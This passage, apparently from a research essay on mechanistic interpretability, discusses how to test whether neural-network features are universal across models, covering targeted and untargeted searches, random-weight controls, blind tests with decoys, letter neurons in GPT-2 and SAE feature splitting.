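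A targeted search can find matches that an untargeted search misses, which helps show both that particular features recur and how often features recur in general. Each missed match lowers the untargeted search's estimate of how many features recur, so finding the missed ones would correct that estimate. But a targeted search can recover only the rare features that somebody has thought to look for.

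#### Checking that two features are the same

Two features can match even though they respond to different things, and a named target makes this easier to detect. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model with a neuron that makes the Spanish translation masculine. If every doctor in the training text is a man and every man is a doctor, the text can't show whether the neuron responds to doctors or to men. One network could learn a neuron for doctors and another a neuron for men, and the two would match perfectly on such text. A sentence about a male patient would distinguish them, but someone has to think of testing it.

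Researchers can then examine the weights, as Olah and colleagues did for curve detectors, but such checks can show less than they seem to. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten papers and found none with a section setting out the assumptions under which its evidence would identify a cause. The papers tended to report measures such as the effect of removing a component as if these were enough. A second audit of 30 papers, by two coders, found the same tendency, although the exact counts depended on the coding rules. The competing explanations of the group-arithmetic networks show why the assumptions matter, since one set of interventions seemed to support an explanation that could not be right for the network being studied.

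Evidence about mechanism is most useful for the claim that a particular feature is universal, because "the same feature" is vague until someone specifies what has to match. To test the claim that features in general are universal, researchers would need to check mechanisms in a representative sample of features. That would be slow, since curve detectors alone took months to study.

#### Reading patterns in afterwards

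People easily find meaning where there is none. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites work showing that the inputs that most activate an arbitrary direction in a network often suggest a plausible meaning for it. In another study, people gave very different meanings to the same directions in the language model BERT, depending on which dataset the examples came from. A researcher who states what a neuron responds to before looking at it can't choose a meaning to fit the examples.

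Other safeguards don't require a named target. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning demonstration in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs because the analysis didn't correct for the number of comparisons. The paper recommends running the same method on a network with the same architecture and random weights. If a similar finding turns up there, training didn't produce it. The paper calls this test a low bar, but it works equally well for searches with or without targets. The test is especially useful for universality, since Chen and Bonner found shared dimensions even in untrained networks.

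Naming the target in advance protects that particular claim from wishful interpretation, but it doesn't affect which targets people choose. Correctly predicting that networks will learn Gabor filters doesn't show that other features are universal.

### Searching widely, then testing

The two kinds of search have nearly opposite weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them. Rai and colleagues describe one way to do this. The researcher starts with a hypothesis about one feature, lists all the features she can find, and then checks whether hers is among them. If it is, she also knows how many other features turned up, so she can report the match as a share of the total. If it isn't, the list may have missed it.

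Reversing the roles would do more for the general claim. A search without targets would choose the features, and a targeted search would test them:

1. List the features of network A with a method that names none in advance, and draw some at random, including ones that nobody can describe.
2. For each one, write down what a match in network B would have to do, and fix a pass mark.
3. Add decoys, such as random directions from network A.
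4. Give the tests to someone who doesn't know which targets are decoys, and have them run every test on network B and on a copy of B with random weights.
5. Report the pass rate for all the targets, including the failures.

None of the studies in the table followed all these steps, though several followed one or two. The second step is possible even for a feature that no one can put into words, because the tester can use network A's activations on new inputs as labels and train a probe to predict them from network B's activations. Chen and Bonner used a similar method. But a probe can succeed even if network B contains the information and never uses it, so after a pass the tester would also need to change the matching direction and observe the effect on B's output, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did with flattery.

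Advance predictions are easier to test on families of features, such as neurons for letters of the alphabet. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for 18 of the 26 letters in GPT-2 medium. Before looking at another model, researchers could predict neurons for all 26, decide how to test for them, and add 26 decoys made of arbitrary groups of equally common tokens. If the test is meant to have a 5% false positive rate, one or two decoys should pass, and ten passing would show that the test is too lenient.

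Testing every letter of the alphabet prevents the researcher from keeping only the easy ones. If the same eight letters were missing from every copy of GPT-2 medium, the cause would probably be the training text or the model's design, whereas chance in training would be a better explanation if each copy lacked different letters. This test works only for families whose members people can predict, so it would reveal little about features that belong to no recognisable family.

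AI systems may make blind testing easier. *Mechanist* (2026) gave three AI systems the central claims of 16 recent interpretability papers, but not the papers or their code. Each system designed and ran its own experiments, and three human experts and two AI models scored the 48 attempts using the same criteria. The study was meant to compare the systems, but its setup would also work well for testing universality, because a tester who hasn't seen the original neurons can't adjust the test until it finds them. A system that had read the paper during training would not be fully blind.

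Researchers can also make a prediction about features in general without naming specific ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg used their theory to predict that when a broad feature splits into narrower ones as an SAE grows, it should return once the SAE is large enough to hold both the broad feature and the narrower ones. They found cases where it did. The prediction was risky because the usual view was that features only become narrower as SAEs grow. But to test it, they had to know which features were broad and which were narrower versions of them, so they used word prefixes, places and species, which people had already sorted into categories.
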